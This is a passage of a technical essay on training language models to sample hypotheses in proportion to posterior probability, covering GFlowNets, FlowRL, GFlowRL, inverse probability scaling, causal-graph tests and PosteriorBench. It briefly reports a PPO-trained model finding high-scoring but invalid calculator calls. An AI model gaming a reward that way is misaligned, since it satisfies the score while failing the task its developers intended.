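GFlowNets begin with the desired distribution. Suppose that every response *y* has a positive score *R*(*y*), and that the model should produce it with probability *R*(*y*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of all the scores. Taking logarithms gives log *Z* + log π(*y*) = log *R*(*y*). The *trajectory-balance* loss is the square of the difference between the two sides:

$$L(y) = \big(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\big)^2$$

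Nobody can compute *Z*, so it is also learned during training. GFlowNets that build molecules or graphs need an extra term, because different sequences of steps can lead to the same object. A model that writes text from left to right doesn't need this term, because it can produce each string of tokens in only one way.

If the loss is zero for every *y*, then π(*y*) = *R*(*y*)/*Z*. The model's probabilities must sum to one, so

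$$1 = \sum_y \pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_y R(y)$$

and the learned *Z* must equal the true sum of the scores.

In the wet lawn example, prior times likelihood gives rain a score of 0.075 and the sprinkler 0.225, so *Z* is 0.30. Suppose the model starts by proposing rain 75% of the time. The difference inside the square is ln(0.30 × 0.75 / 0.075), or about +1.10, for rain and −1.10 for the sprinkler. Each update changes log π(*y*) in the direction that shrinks the difference, so the model proposes rain less often and the sprinkler more often. When rain reaches 25%, both differences are zero and the updates stop, whereas training for expected reward would have continued until the model no longer proposed rain.

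Zhu and colleagues prove that if the responses come from the model in training, the expected gradient of the trajectory balance loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL from π to *R*/*Z*. With *R*(*y*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) e<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup>, minimizing this reverse KL is equivalent to optimizing the KL-penalized objective. Trajectory balance therefore has the same target, the tilted distribution, even though it is called "distribution matching".

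The main advantage is that training responses can come from sources other than the current model. A sufficiently flexible model can bring the loss to zero on every response at once, so training on stored responses or another model's responses leads to the same solution, as long as the source gives every response some chance of appearing. Ordinary policy gradients need samples from the current model or a correction for the difference between that model and the source.

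### The reasoning chain as a hidden variable

The application to language models goes back to Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, a group that included Bengio. They treated a chain of reasoning as a hidden variable that connects a question to its answer. Writing *x* for the question, *s* for the chain and *a* for the answer,

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, s)$$

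The posterior over chains *s*, given the question *x* and the answer *a*, is proportional to the prior *p*(*s* | *x*) times the likelihood *p*(*a* | *x*, *s*). A frozen copy of the language model computes both factors, and their product is the reward. Another copy learns to sample chains in proportion to this reward.

One of their examples closely resembles hypothesis generation. A story begins with a hungry cat and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry, and the sampler has to supply the middle, for instance that the cat ate a mouse. The sampler in the 2025 Scientist AI design has the same task, with data in place of the ending and a theory in place of the middle.

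Their loss, a variant called subtrajectory balance, applies the same consistency condition to every stretch of a chain, so unfinished chains also provide a training signal. The training chains came from the current model, the same model at altered temperatures, and a *replay buffer*, a store of chains from earlier in training.

Their clearest test of proportional sampling involved no reasoning. They asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random whole number up to 100. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution heavily skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

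On the reasoning tasks they measured accuracy. For integer arithmetic with a limited calculator, they gave the model 50 worked solutions and 1,000 further problems with answers:

| Method | 3 numbers (%) | 4 numbers (%) | 5 numbers, longer than in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

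The PPO model had found chains that scored highly but weren't valid calculator calls. In another task, the model sampled ten rationales and took a majority vote to decide whether sentences from movie reviews were subjective. With ten labeled examples, GFlowNet training reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 87.7%.

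These results are impressive for the amount of data, but they don't show that the chains followed the posterior. Hu and colleagues also point out that their method improves inference without improving the model's knowledge. If the frozen copy is miscalibrated, the sampler learns a miscalibrated posterior.

### Scaling to long responses

The chains in those experiments were short. In a response of 8,000 tokens, log π(*y*) is a sum of 8,000 terms, and the gradient of the squared difference can explode. FlowRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, makes several changes to cope with this:

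- It divides log π(*y*) and log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) by the length of the response.
- A small new network estimates log *Z* from the prompt.
- Clipped weights correct for responses that came from a slightly older version of the model.

The score is the reference probability times an exponential function of the correctness reward, with a strength corresponding to β = 1/15. The method also standardizes rewards within each group, so that strength varies with the model's success rate.

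On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL brought Qwen2.5-32B to an average accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO. With the 7B model, FlowRL reached 35.6% and GRPO 32.5%. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, gave FlowRL's solutions nearly twice the diversity score of the best competing method.

FlowRL is not reliably more accurate than GRPO. Li, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method, and FlowRL averaged 40.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

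Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that the network for log *Z* mostly caused trouble. The gradient exploded in 55 of 421 training steps. When they replaced the network's output with random numbers, average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. They conclude that FlowRL's gains can't come from its normalizer.

That experiment is weaker evidence about distribution matching than it seems. If the responses come from the current model and have similar lengths, a wrong value of log *Z* adds noise but doesn't change the average gradient, just as subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't. The model could therefore be approaching its target even with a random *Z*, and the final accuracy wouldn't show whether it was. A test on a simple artificial target with three peaks is more damaging, because both versions of FlowRL produced nearly uniform samples.

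GFlowRL drops the extra network and estimates log *Z* by averaging over the group of responses that GRPO-style training already generates. It also limits the influence of responses with an extreme difference. The resulting method was stable where FlowRL failed:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (%) | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
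| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics (%) | 74.5 | 75.8 | did not converge | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, mathematics (%) | 81.3 | 82.4 | did not converge | 83.4 |

GFlowRL trained the largest model for 30 steps, and GRPO trained it for 100. The judge in this study, o4-mini, rated diversity on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave GRPO 1.2, FlowRL 2.6 and GFlowRL 3.9. These ratings don't measure whether a model samples in proportion to probability.

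### What dividing by length does to the target

Liu and colleagues prove that a loss of zero gives the tilted distribution, but only without the division by length. With it, the zero-loss solution is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(|y|\,(r(y)/\beta - \log Z)\big)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens. They regard the distortion as mild, on the grounds that responses to the same problem have fairly similar lengths.

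Length adjustment can change the distribution substantially when responses differ in length. Suppose the reference model gives A with probability 0.30 in 1,000 tokens, B with probability 0.10 in 2,000 tokens, and a wrong answer otherwise. The tilted distribution keeps A three times as common as B. The length-adjusted solution gives A 60% and B 40%, which doubles B's odds relative to A only because B takes more tokens.

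The tilt also gets stronger as responses get longer. At 1,000 tokens and β = 1/15, the formula multiplies every reward by 15,000, so a reward advantage of 0.001 multiplies the odds of one response over another by more than three million. If rewards are only 0 or 1, this doesn't further distort the balance among correct answers. If the reward were a log-likelihood, the formula would count the evidence for a 100-token theory 100 times.

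A simple alternative would be to divide the entire difference, including log *Z* and log *R*(*y*), by the length. This would shrink the gradients of long responses without changing the zero-loss solution.

The method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, called DMPO, has the same problem in another form. It adds to the GRPO loss the mean squared difference between two distributions over the responses in a group. In the target distribution, each response's share is proportional to e<sup>*r*/α</sup>. In the model's distribution, the share is computed from the response's average log-probability per token. Li, Li and colleagues state that with enough weight on this term, the model samples in proportion to e<sup>*r*/α</sup>. But if all the responses have *L* tokens, matching the two distributions makes π(*y*) proportional to e<sup>*Lr*/α</sup> within the group. The target also doesn't cover responses outside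 the group.

DMPO still produced better answers. On optimization puzzles, such as finding a short route through several cities, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model trained with DMPO reached 43.1% of the quality of a good conventional solver, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. One version of pass@k training found valid solutions slightly more often than DMPO, but its quality score was only 34.8%. In mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the puzzles, about the same as GRPO, so the gain came from combining the matching term with GRPO. DMPO's training runs also had lower entropy than GRPO's, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to a wider spread of probability.

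### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Inverse probability scaling, in which Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, works on whole outcomes instead of strings. The push on each logit becomes

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - \pi_i \sum_k r_k$$

and it is zero when π<sub>*i*</sub> = *r*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ*r*<sub>*k*</sub>. The model then samples in direct proportion to reward, with no exponential.

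Counting outcomes also keeps a hypothesis from being sampled more often just because it can be worded in more ways. In one experiment, two destinations on a grid had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO collapsed onto the destination with more paths, whereas the scaled version visited both at similar rates. Trajectory balance with the same score for each path would have sampled the destination with more paths five times as often as the other.

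Their most relevant test is HypoSpace, a benchmark in which many hypotheses fit the same observations and a program can list them all. They measured the share of valid hypotheses that each fine-tuned language model recovered:

| Task | GRPO (%) | FlowRL (%) | Inverse scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of interventions | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
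| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

This is strong evidence of better coverage, which an Explainer needs, but it doesn't test whether the model samples in proportion to probability. On the grid, where the target distribution was known exactly, scaling reduced the distance from the target by almost 90% in two dimensions (from 0.028 to 0.003) but by less than 30% in four.

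In practice, the algorithm estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group, and it can't reward an outcome that the group doesn't contain. Larger groups did not reliably help. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and a limit that keeps rare outcomes from receiving extreme weights.

### Correct solutions and probable theories

All these methods base their reward on a check of the answer. The table below compares what perfect training would do with this reward in two situations. In the first, answers A and B are both correct, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 30% and 10%. In the second, the check rewards naming the true cause of a wet lawn. Rain is the cause on a quarter of the mornings, and the reference model already names causes in the right proportions. All penalties and bonuses have a coefficient of 0.1.

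| Objective | Share of B | Share of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward alone | anything from 0% to 100% | 0% |
| Entropy bonus | 50% | 0.7% |
| Pass@8 | anything from 0% to 100% | 46% |
| Forward KL penalty | 24% | 4% |
| Reverse KL penalty, or trajectory balance with the same target | 25% | 0.2% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 50% | 25% |

Most of the methods that preserve alternative correct solutions lose less probable hypotheses. Matching an exponentiated correctness reward spreads probability over solutions that are all correct. But at most one of several competing theories may be true, so a less probable theory earns less reward on average, and the exponential greatly magnifies this modest disadvantage.

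Inverse probability scaling avoids this because it samples theories in proportion to their average reward, and the average reward for naming a theory equals its posterior probability. However, the published algorithm passes the scaled rewards to GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. If each morning has a single true cause, all the rewarded responses in a group receive the same scaled reward, and the division cancels the scaling. Developers would have to remove the division, because otherwise the method reduces to ordinary GRPO, which drives the probability of answering "rain" toward zero.

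Even then, the approach needs many cases whose correct answer eventually became known. Scientists want hypotheses for unsettled questions, where no program can check the answer, so the reward has to come from the evidence, as prior times likelihood. With this reward, a sampler that reaches zero trajectory balance loss samples from the posterior. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (2024) trains samplers for the same kind of product, a generative model's prior times a likelihood from any black-box function, and proves its objective correct in the limit. Switching an existing training system to this reward would be easy, but computing the reward is hard.

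### Who computes the likelihood?

If a theory is a simulation or an equation with a stated amount of random error, a program can calculate its likelihood, which is how probable the data are under the theory. For theories in ordinary language, like the one about the billing program, someone or something has to estimate the likelihood.

Hu and colleagues use the language model for this, taking the probability it assigns to the answer's text after each chain. This is convenient, but that probability depends on both how likely the event is and how people tend to describe it. A surprising result described in a stock phrase can be assigned a higher probability than an expected result described in unusual words.

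An attempt to optimize prompts shows how this can go wrong. In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write instructions for another language model, given a handful of examples of the task. They treated this as posterior inference, with the instruction as the theory and the examples as the data. The likelihood correlated only weakly with accuracy on new examples, so they replaced it with a count of correct answers.

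The replacement worked well for finding a good instruction. The method averaged 78.7% on six text classification tasks, compared with 76.0% for the best competitor. But a count of correct answers can greatly understate how strongly the evidence supports one instruction over another. Suppose one instruction gets 16 of 16 examples right and another gets 8, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 when an instruction succeeds and 0.1 when it fails. The first instruction's likelihood is about 43 million times the second's, but its count is only twice as high. A sampler that uses the count would therefore sample in proportion to a quantity that doesn't measure the weight of the evidence.

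A specialized estimator could do better. The Predictor in the 2026 Scientist AI design could in principle supply both the prior and the likelihood, but the Predictor's errors would carry over to the sampler.

Proportional training passes such mistakes on in full. If the estimator gives a theory one fifth of its proper likelihood, the theory's odds against its rivals also fall to one fifth. In the folder example, theory C would drop from 20% of the samples to 4.8%, the estimated risk would drop from 13.1% to 4.2%, and the guardrail would allow the deletion. An error of just 1.6% on each of 100 separate observations is enough to cause this, if the errors all point the same way.

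Proportional sampling offers some protection against a flawed score. A reward maximizer that finds a nonsensical theory with the highest score will produce nothing else, much as PPO did with its invalid calculator calls. A proportional sampler will also produce other theories, in proportion to their scores. But if the nonsensical theory's score is ten times the total for all the others, the sampler will still produce it 91% of the time.

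### Starting from a reward-trained model

In this scheme, a reward-trained reasoner could supply the prior, as the reference model inside the score, or the starting point for the sampler. Using it as the prior would be a mistake. If reinforcement learning has made the model a hundred times less likely to propose theory C, then C's score is a hundred times too low, and even a perfectly trained sampler would reproduce that error. The prior should come from another source, such as a rule that favors short theories, or the base model if its frequencies are good enough.

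The reasoner has an advantage over a base model as a starting point. Suppose a theory takes 20 reasoning steps to reach. A base model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the chain once in about 1,250 attempts, while a trained reasoner that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in more than a third of its attempts. Without that skill, a model may almost never reach many good theories.

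The danger is that the loss applies only to theories that turn up in training. The proof in *GFlowRL* has the same restriction, because it requires the difference to be zero only for responses that the model can sample. Suppose the sampler in the folder example has stopped producing theory C. It can still give A and B the correct ratio, at 62.5% and 37.5%, and learn a *Z* that is 80% of the true value. Every sample then has a loss of zero, and the guardrail reports a risk of 1.4%.

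If the model does sample C, trajectory balance responds strongly. At a probability of one in 10,000, the difference inside the square is about −7.8, far larger in magnitude than for the other theories. But with training in groups of eight, C would appear in only about one in 1,250 groups. A sampler that learns only from its own recent output, as in FlowRL and GFlowRL, could finish training before C appears.

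The freedom to train on responses from any source helps here. A replay buffer can keep a rare theory after a single appearance, so the model can train on it repeatedly. Hu and colleagues put their 50 worked solutions into the buffer at the start, and Cho and colleagues filled theirs with prompts from the reference model. Developers of a hypothesis sampler could fill a buffer with theories from the base model and the scientific literature, and use the reward-trained model to work out the harder ones. These methods don't help with a theory that is missing from every source.

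Existing results suggest that proportional training helps with search, but they don't show whether it recovers lost modes. Starting from a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoner, GFlowRL raised pass@16 on a programming benchmark from 49.5% to 58.1%, while GRPO reached 52.3%. Because the baseline is the distilled model, these scores don't show whether an earlier ancestor could already solve any of the newly solved problems. A low training loss doesn't settle the question either. The loss is equally low whether a sampler proposes every theory in the right proportion or has dropped some theories and kept the right proportions among the rest. To distinguish these cases, researchers need problems for which they can list every theory and calculate its posterior probability.

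## How closely trained samplers match a known posterior

A program can compute the exact posterior over causal graphs when there are only a few variables. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, so the program can multiply the prior by the likelihood for each one and divide each product by their sum.

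### Exact posteriors over small causal graphs

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, checked a GFlowNet against the exact posterior. Their sampler starts with no arrows and repeatedly either adds one or stops. The reward is again prior times likelihood. They generated 20 random five-variable networks, drew 100 observations from each, and trained a separate sampler on each dataset. The samplers' probabilities for individual arrows and for longer causal paths closely matched the exact posterior probabilities.

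In *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), a similar sampler also generated the strength of each causal effect. Over 20 datasets, its arrow probabilities had a root-mean-square error of 0.018, compared with 0.215 for the best of seven older methods.

Correct arrow probabilities don't guarantee correct theories, though. Suppose the evidence supports two graphs equally, one with both arrow 1 and arrow 2 and the other with neither. A sampler that includes exactly one arrow, chosen at random, gives each arrow its correct probability of 0.5 but never produces either graph.

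*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) therefore compared whole distributions over graphs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap.

| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, exploratory samples | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
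| Trajectory balance, the model's own samples | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, the model's own samples | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, exploratory samples with importance weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

For scale, a sampler that dropped theories holding 60% of the posterior, and sampled the rest in proportion to their probability, would have a divergence of about 0.27. If the dropped theories held 0.15% of the posterior, the divergence would be 0.0005.

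The first two rows use the same loss, so the difference in their results comes from exploration. FlowRL and GFlowRL also train on the model's own recent output, so the excellent result in the first row is not evidence for them. A pretrained language model may explore better than a network trained from scratch, unless reward training has narrowed the range of its outputs.

Exact comparison quickly becomes impractical as graphs grow. *Causal Discovery in Astrophysics* (2024) took a few hours to compute the exact posterior for seven properties of galaxies and their black holes, and found a GFlowNet's results highly consistent with it. With eight variables, there would be hundreds of times as many possible graphs. Exploration also matters more in larger graphs. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) compared three algorithms and found no consistent winner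 with five to eight variables, but its own exploration method had a clear advantage with nine or more.

More data can also make training harder, because the posterior concentrates on a few graphs and a single arrow can change a graph's score enormously. Deleu and colleagues had more trouble fitting their network as datasets grew. Rescaling the scores would make training easier, but it would change the target distribution, as a temperature does.

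*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* includes a check for cases where nobody can compute the exact posterior. If a sampler is correct, the log-probability it gives a theory equals the log of prior times likelihood minus a constant, so plotting one against the other gives a line of slope 1. On measurements of 11 proteins, the slope was fairly close to 1 with 100 observations but not with all 4,200. Like a low trajectory-balance loss, a slope near 1 doesn't rule out a lost mode.

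The designers of the 2025 Scientist AI cite these experiments as evidence that a network can learn to sample causal theories from a posterior, but they note that the theories were short and specialized.

### PosteriorBench

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test on a language model. The target is the distribution of the model's responses to a prompt, restricted to those that show a chosen behavior. For example, Qwen3.5-0.8B uses a certain swear word in about one in 18,000 answers to "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?" The task is to build a sampler that produces such answers often, and in the same relative proportions as the original model.

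Writing *p*(*y*) for the model's probability of a response and *S* for the set of responses with the behavior, the target is

$$p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in S]}{p(S)}$$

This is a Bayesian posterior in which the model supplies the prior and the likelihood is 1 for responses in *S* and 0 for all others.

With the model's reasoning switched off, the researchers drew 50 million responses of at most 50 tokens to each of 20 prompts. They used text patterns to identify seven behaviors, such as using a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. Each of the 21 tasks pairs a prompt with a behavior whose probability ranges from about one in 100,000 to one in 10. Every response that matches the task's pattern, called a hit, is an exact sample from the target distribution.

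At least 10% of a sampler's responses must be hits, and each response may use at most two inferences, where an inference is generating a response, computing its probability, or taking a training step on it. Forward KL, computed on 250 exact samples that the researchers hold back, shows whether the sampler covers the target. Reverse KL, computed on the sampler's own hits, shows whether those hits are realistic. The researchers cap each response's contribution to forward KL at 50 so that a single missing response can't make the score infinite. A sampler that fails the 10% requirement gets the scores of one that always returns the same response.

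The baseline, plain fine-tuning, draws responses from the original model and trains the model to imitate the hits. Xun and colleagues compared it with GFlowNet training and four other published training methods. They also tried two approaches that need no training: choosing the best of many system prompts written by another language model, and *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations.

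Prompting and steering needed little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences. Fine-tuning caught up with them at about a million and continued to improve. None of the published training methods was more efficient than fine-tuning. At about 500,000 inferences, fine-tuning averaged a forward KL of 10.0 and a reverse KL of 17.2, compared with 13.5 and 20.5 for GFlowNet training. GFlowNet training had a slightly lower reverse KL at its largest budget, but the difference was less than one standard error.

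The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives forward and reverse KL for one run of each method on five tasks, with each training method at its largest budget:

| Behavior | Original probability | Fine-tuning | GFlowNet | Selected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 1 in 40 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 16.0 |
| Mentions goblins | 1 in 9,000 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 7.8 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 11.2 |
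| Swearing, "get sandbagged" prompt | 1 in 18,000 | 3.1 / 4.3 | 9.1 / 2.8 | 25.1 / 25.2 |
| Mentions ChatGPT | 1 in 20,000 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 4.8 / 1.6 | 18.2 / 8.6 |
| Swearing, video game prompt | 1 in 56,000 | 6.7 / 6.6 | 7.8 / 2.7 | 20.8 / 18.7 |

On the three rarest behaviors in the table, GFlowNet training had the lower reverse KL and the higher forward KL, so its hits were realistic but covered less of the target. With a forward KL of 9.1, the probability that the sampler gives to a response drawn from the target is typically too low by a factor of about 9,000, compared with about 22 for a forward KL of 3.1. The replay buffer may contribute to the narrower coverage, because it keeps the hits that are most probable under the original model.

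This is the wrong kind of error for a hypothesis sampler, because a narrow sampler already produces realistic theories with poor coverage. Importance weighting could correct it only with many more draws. Xun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that estimates the number of draws needed by dividing the exponential of the forward KL by the hit rate. On the "get sandbagged" task, this gives about 10,000 draws for the GFlowNet sampler and about 120 for the fine-tuned one. With too few draws, the weighted estimates of *p*(*S*) were mostly too low. A guardrail that relied on such estimates would tend to understate the probability of rare events.

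The sample responses suggest why prompting reaches a limit. When the original model happens to swear, it usually does so in the middle of an ordinary explanation of the phrase, whereas a model whose system prompt asks for swearing tends to shout abuse. Asking a model for unusual theories might similarly change the character of all its proposals without recovering the particular theories it had neglected.

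### Too few successes to learn from

At about 500,000 inferences, every failed run of the published training methods was on a behavior with a probability below 1%, and most were on behaviors with a probability below one in 10,000. These methods learn mainly from hits that the model produces during training, and it produces almost none at the start.

GFlowNet training uses two inferences for each fresh response, one to generate it and one to compute its probability under the original model, so a budget of 100,000 inferences allows at most 50,000 fresh responses. On the rarest task, the original model produces a hit about once in 98,000 responses, so there is a 60% chance that 50,000 of its responses contain no hits. With 250,000 responses, the chance is still 8%, and the expected number of hits is between two and three.

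Before the first hit, every response gets the same reward, so the reward gives no indication of where to look. After the first hit, training makes similar responses more common, which can leave other kinds of hit undiscovered. Xun and colleagues found that lowering the required hit rate to 1% hardly helped. Most of the samplers that still failed had produced no hits in 1,024 draws.

Fine-tuning also needs many draws to find rare hits. Of a million inferences, it uses about 750,000 to draw responses, which yields about eight hits on the rarest task. But all of these hits come from the original model, so even a small set is an unbiased sample of the target. A method that learns from its own output starts with equally few hits, and those early hits then shape the distribution from which it draws later ones.

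The choice of checkpoint also affects how closely a sampler matches the posterior. GFlowNet training normally keeps the checkpoint with the highest average log-reward, which can bring back the narrowing that the training objective was meant to prevent. On 12 of the tasks, this rule gave a forward KL of 25.5, and five runs failed. PosteriorBench instead ranks checkpoints by estimated reverse KL and checks their hit rate, which reduced the forward KL to 10.9 and the failures to one.

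### From text patterns to theories

PosteriorBench gives reason to doubt that proportional training will recover a theory the model has almost stopped proposing. But the evidence is indirect, because sampling theories differs from the benchmark's tasks in several ways.

One difference is that a theory can be scored by degree, not just as right or wrong. A causal graph with three of its four arrows right usually fits the data better than one with none right, so the score can guide a sampler before it finds the best graph. Xun and colleagues deliberately gave every method only a yes or no for each response and left out methods that need a continuous score, though they acknowledge that such a score can guide learning before the first success.

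Graded scores can also mislead the sampler. In the folder example, nobody has opened the folder for two months. The partial theory "a program reads this folder" makes that surprising, so it fits worse than "nothing uses the folder". The theory explains the record only after the sampler adds "once a quarter". A sampler that builds theories step by step would have to pass through a theory that fits worse to reach theory C.

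The benchmark also compares strings rather than theories. Suppose each theory has 1,000 equally likely wordings, and a sampler proposes theories exactly in proportion to their probability but always words each one the same way. Its reverse KL over strings is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, while its KL over theories is zero. Grouping strings by meaning cannot increase the KL divergence, so some of the error that PosteriorBench measures may be harmless for this purpose, though the benchmark doesn't show how much.

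In other respects the benchmark is easier than the real task. The model computes the prior exactly, and the text pattern gives the likelihood without error. When Xun and colleagues used longer responses and a language model as judge, every method did worse, partly because KL accumulates over tokens. Fine-tuning overfitted its 696 examples of one behavior and 2,860 of the other. Prompting and steering still had large errors on two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, but the researchers didn't test training methods at that size.

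PosteriorBench and the causal-graph experiments also trained a new sampler for every target, which amortized inference is supposed to avoid. Running a million inferences to prepare for each new question would take far too much computation. Neither measures whether a sampler trained on some questions gives the right proportions on others.

### A fidelity test for theory samplers

Existing tests of language models cover parts of what is needed. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemma-4-31B-it had to weigh four hypotheses, two of which the observation ruled out. Without reasoning, it identified the most probable hypothesis but gave the wrong probabilities, whereas with reasoning it calculated the posterior exactly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) generates small datasets for which the correct probability of an outcome can be any multiple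 of 0.02. Both papers test how well a model weighs possibilities that the prompt supplies. HypoSpace requires a model to come up with hypotheses, but Sinha and colleagues used it to measure coverage, not proportions.

A test for theory samplers could combine these ideas with the causal-graph experiments:

1. Generate many datasets from random five-variable graphs, and compute the exact posterior over all 29,281 graphs for each. About 100 observations per dataset would usually leave several graphs plausible.
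2. Give the model the data and the prior in words, and ask for one theory per response without listing the options.
3. Have a program translate each response into a graph, so that every wording of a theory counts as the same theory.
4. Train the sampler on some datasets and test it on others.
5. Compare the frequency of each graph with its posterior probability.

The comparison should include forward KL. Reverse KL is easier to estimate because it requires only the sampler's own output, but it penalizes missing theories too lightly. A sampler that never produces theory C but keeps A and B in proportion has a reverse KL of only 0.22 and an infinite forward KL. The test should also report the error in the posterior predictive, because a guardrail acts on that prediction. For an Explainer, a better measure would be the number of draws needed to propose theories that together hold, say, 95% of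 the posterior probability.

PosteriorBench requires each sampler to compute its probability of giving any particular response, which is impractical for a reasoning model's theories. The test would instead have to estimate these probabilities by counting how often each theory appears, and such estimates are noisy. With 1,000 draws from a posterior spread evenly over 100 theories, even a perfect sampler would have a measured total variation distance of about 0.13 from the posterior. Testers should therefore compare each model with an exact sampler that makes the same number of draws.

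To isolate the effect of reward training, researchers should ask the same questions of a base model, the reward-trained model built from it, and versions of both after proportional fine-tuning. Sorting theories by how often the reward-trained model proposed them before this fine-tuning would create difficulty levels like PosteriorBench's and show how rare a theory can become before fine-tuning fails to restore it.

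The test can go beyond five variables. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) checks samplers against exact arrow probabilities for networks of up to 20 variables. Another check does not require an exact posterior. "A causes B, which causes C", the reverse chain, and "B causes both A and C" fit observational data equally well, and under the scoring that Deleu and colleagues used, all three have the same posterior probability. A faithful sampler must produce them equally often, however many other variables there are. On real protein data, one of the older methods in their comparison returned only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples, while their GFlowNet found several graphs that were equivalent to one another.

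Testers could then replace the exact likelihood with a language model's estimate and train the sampler again. Any additional error would come from the estimate.
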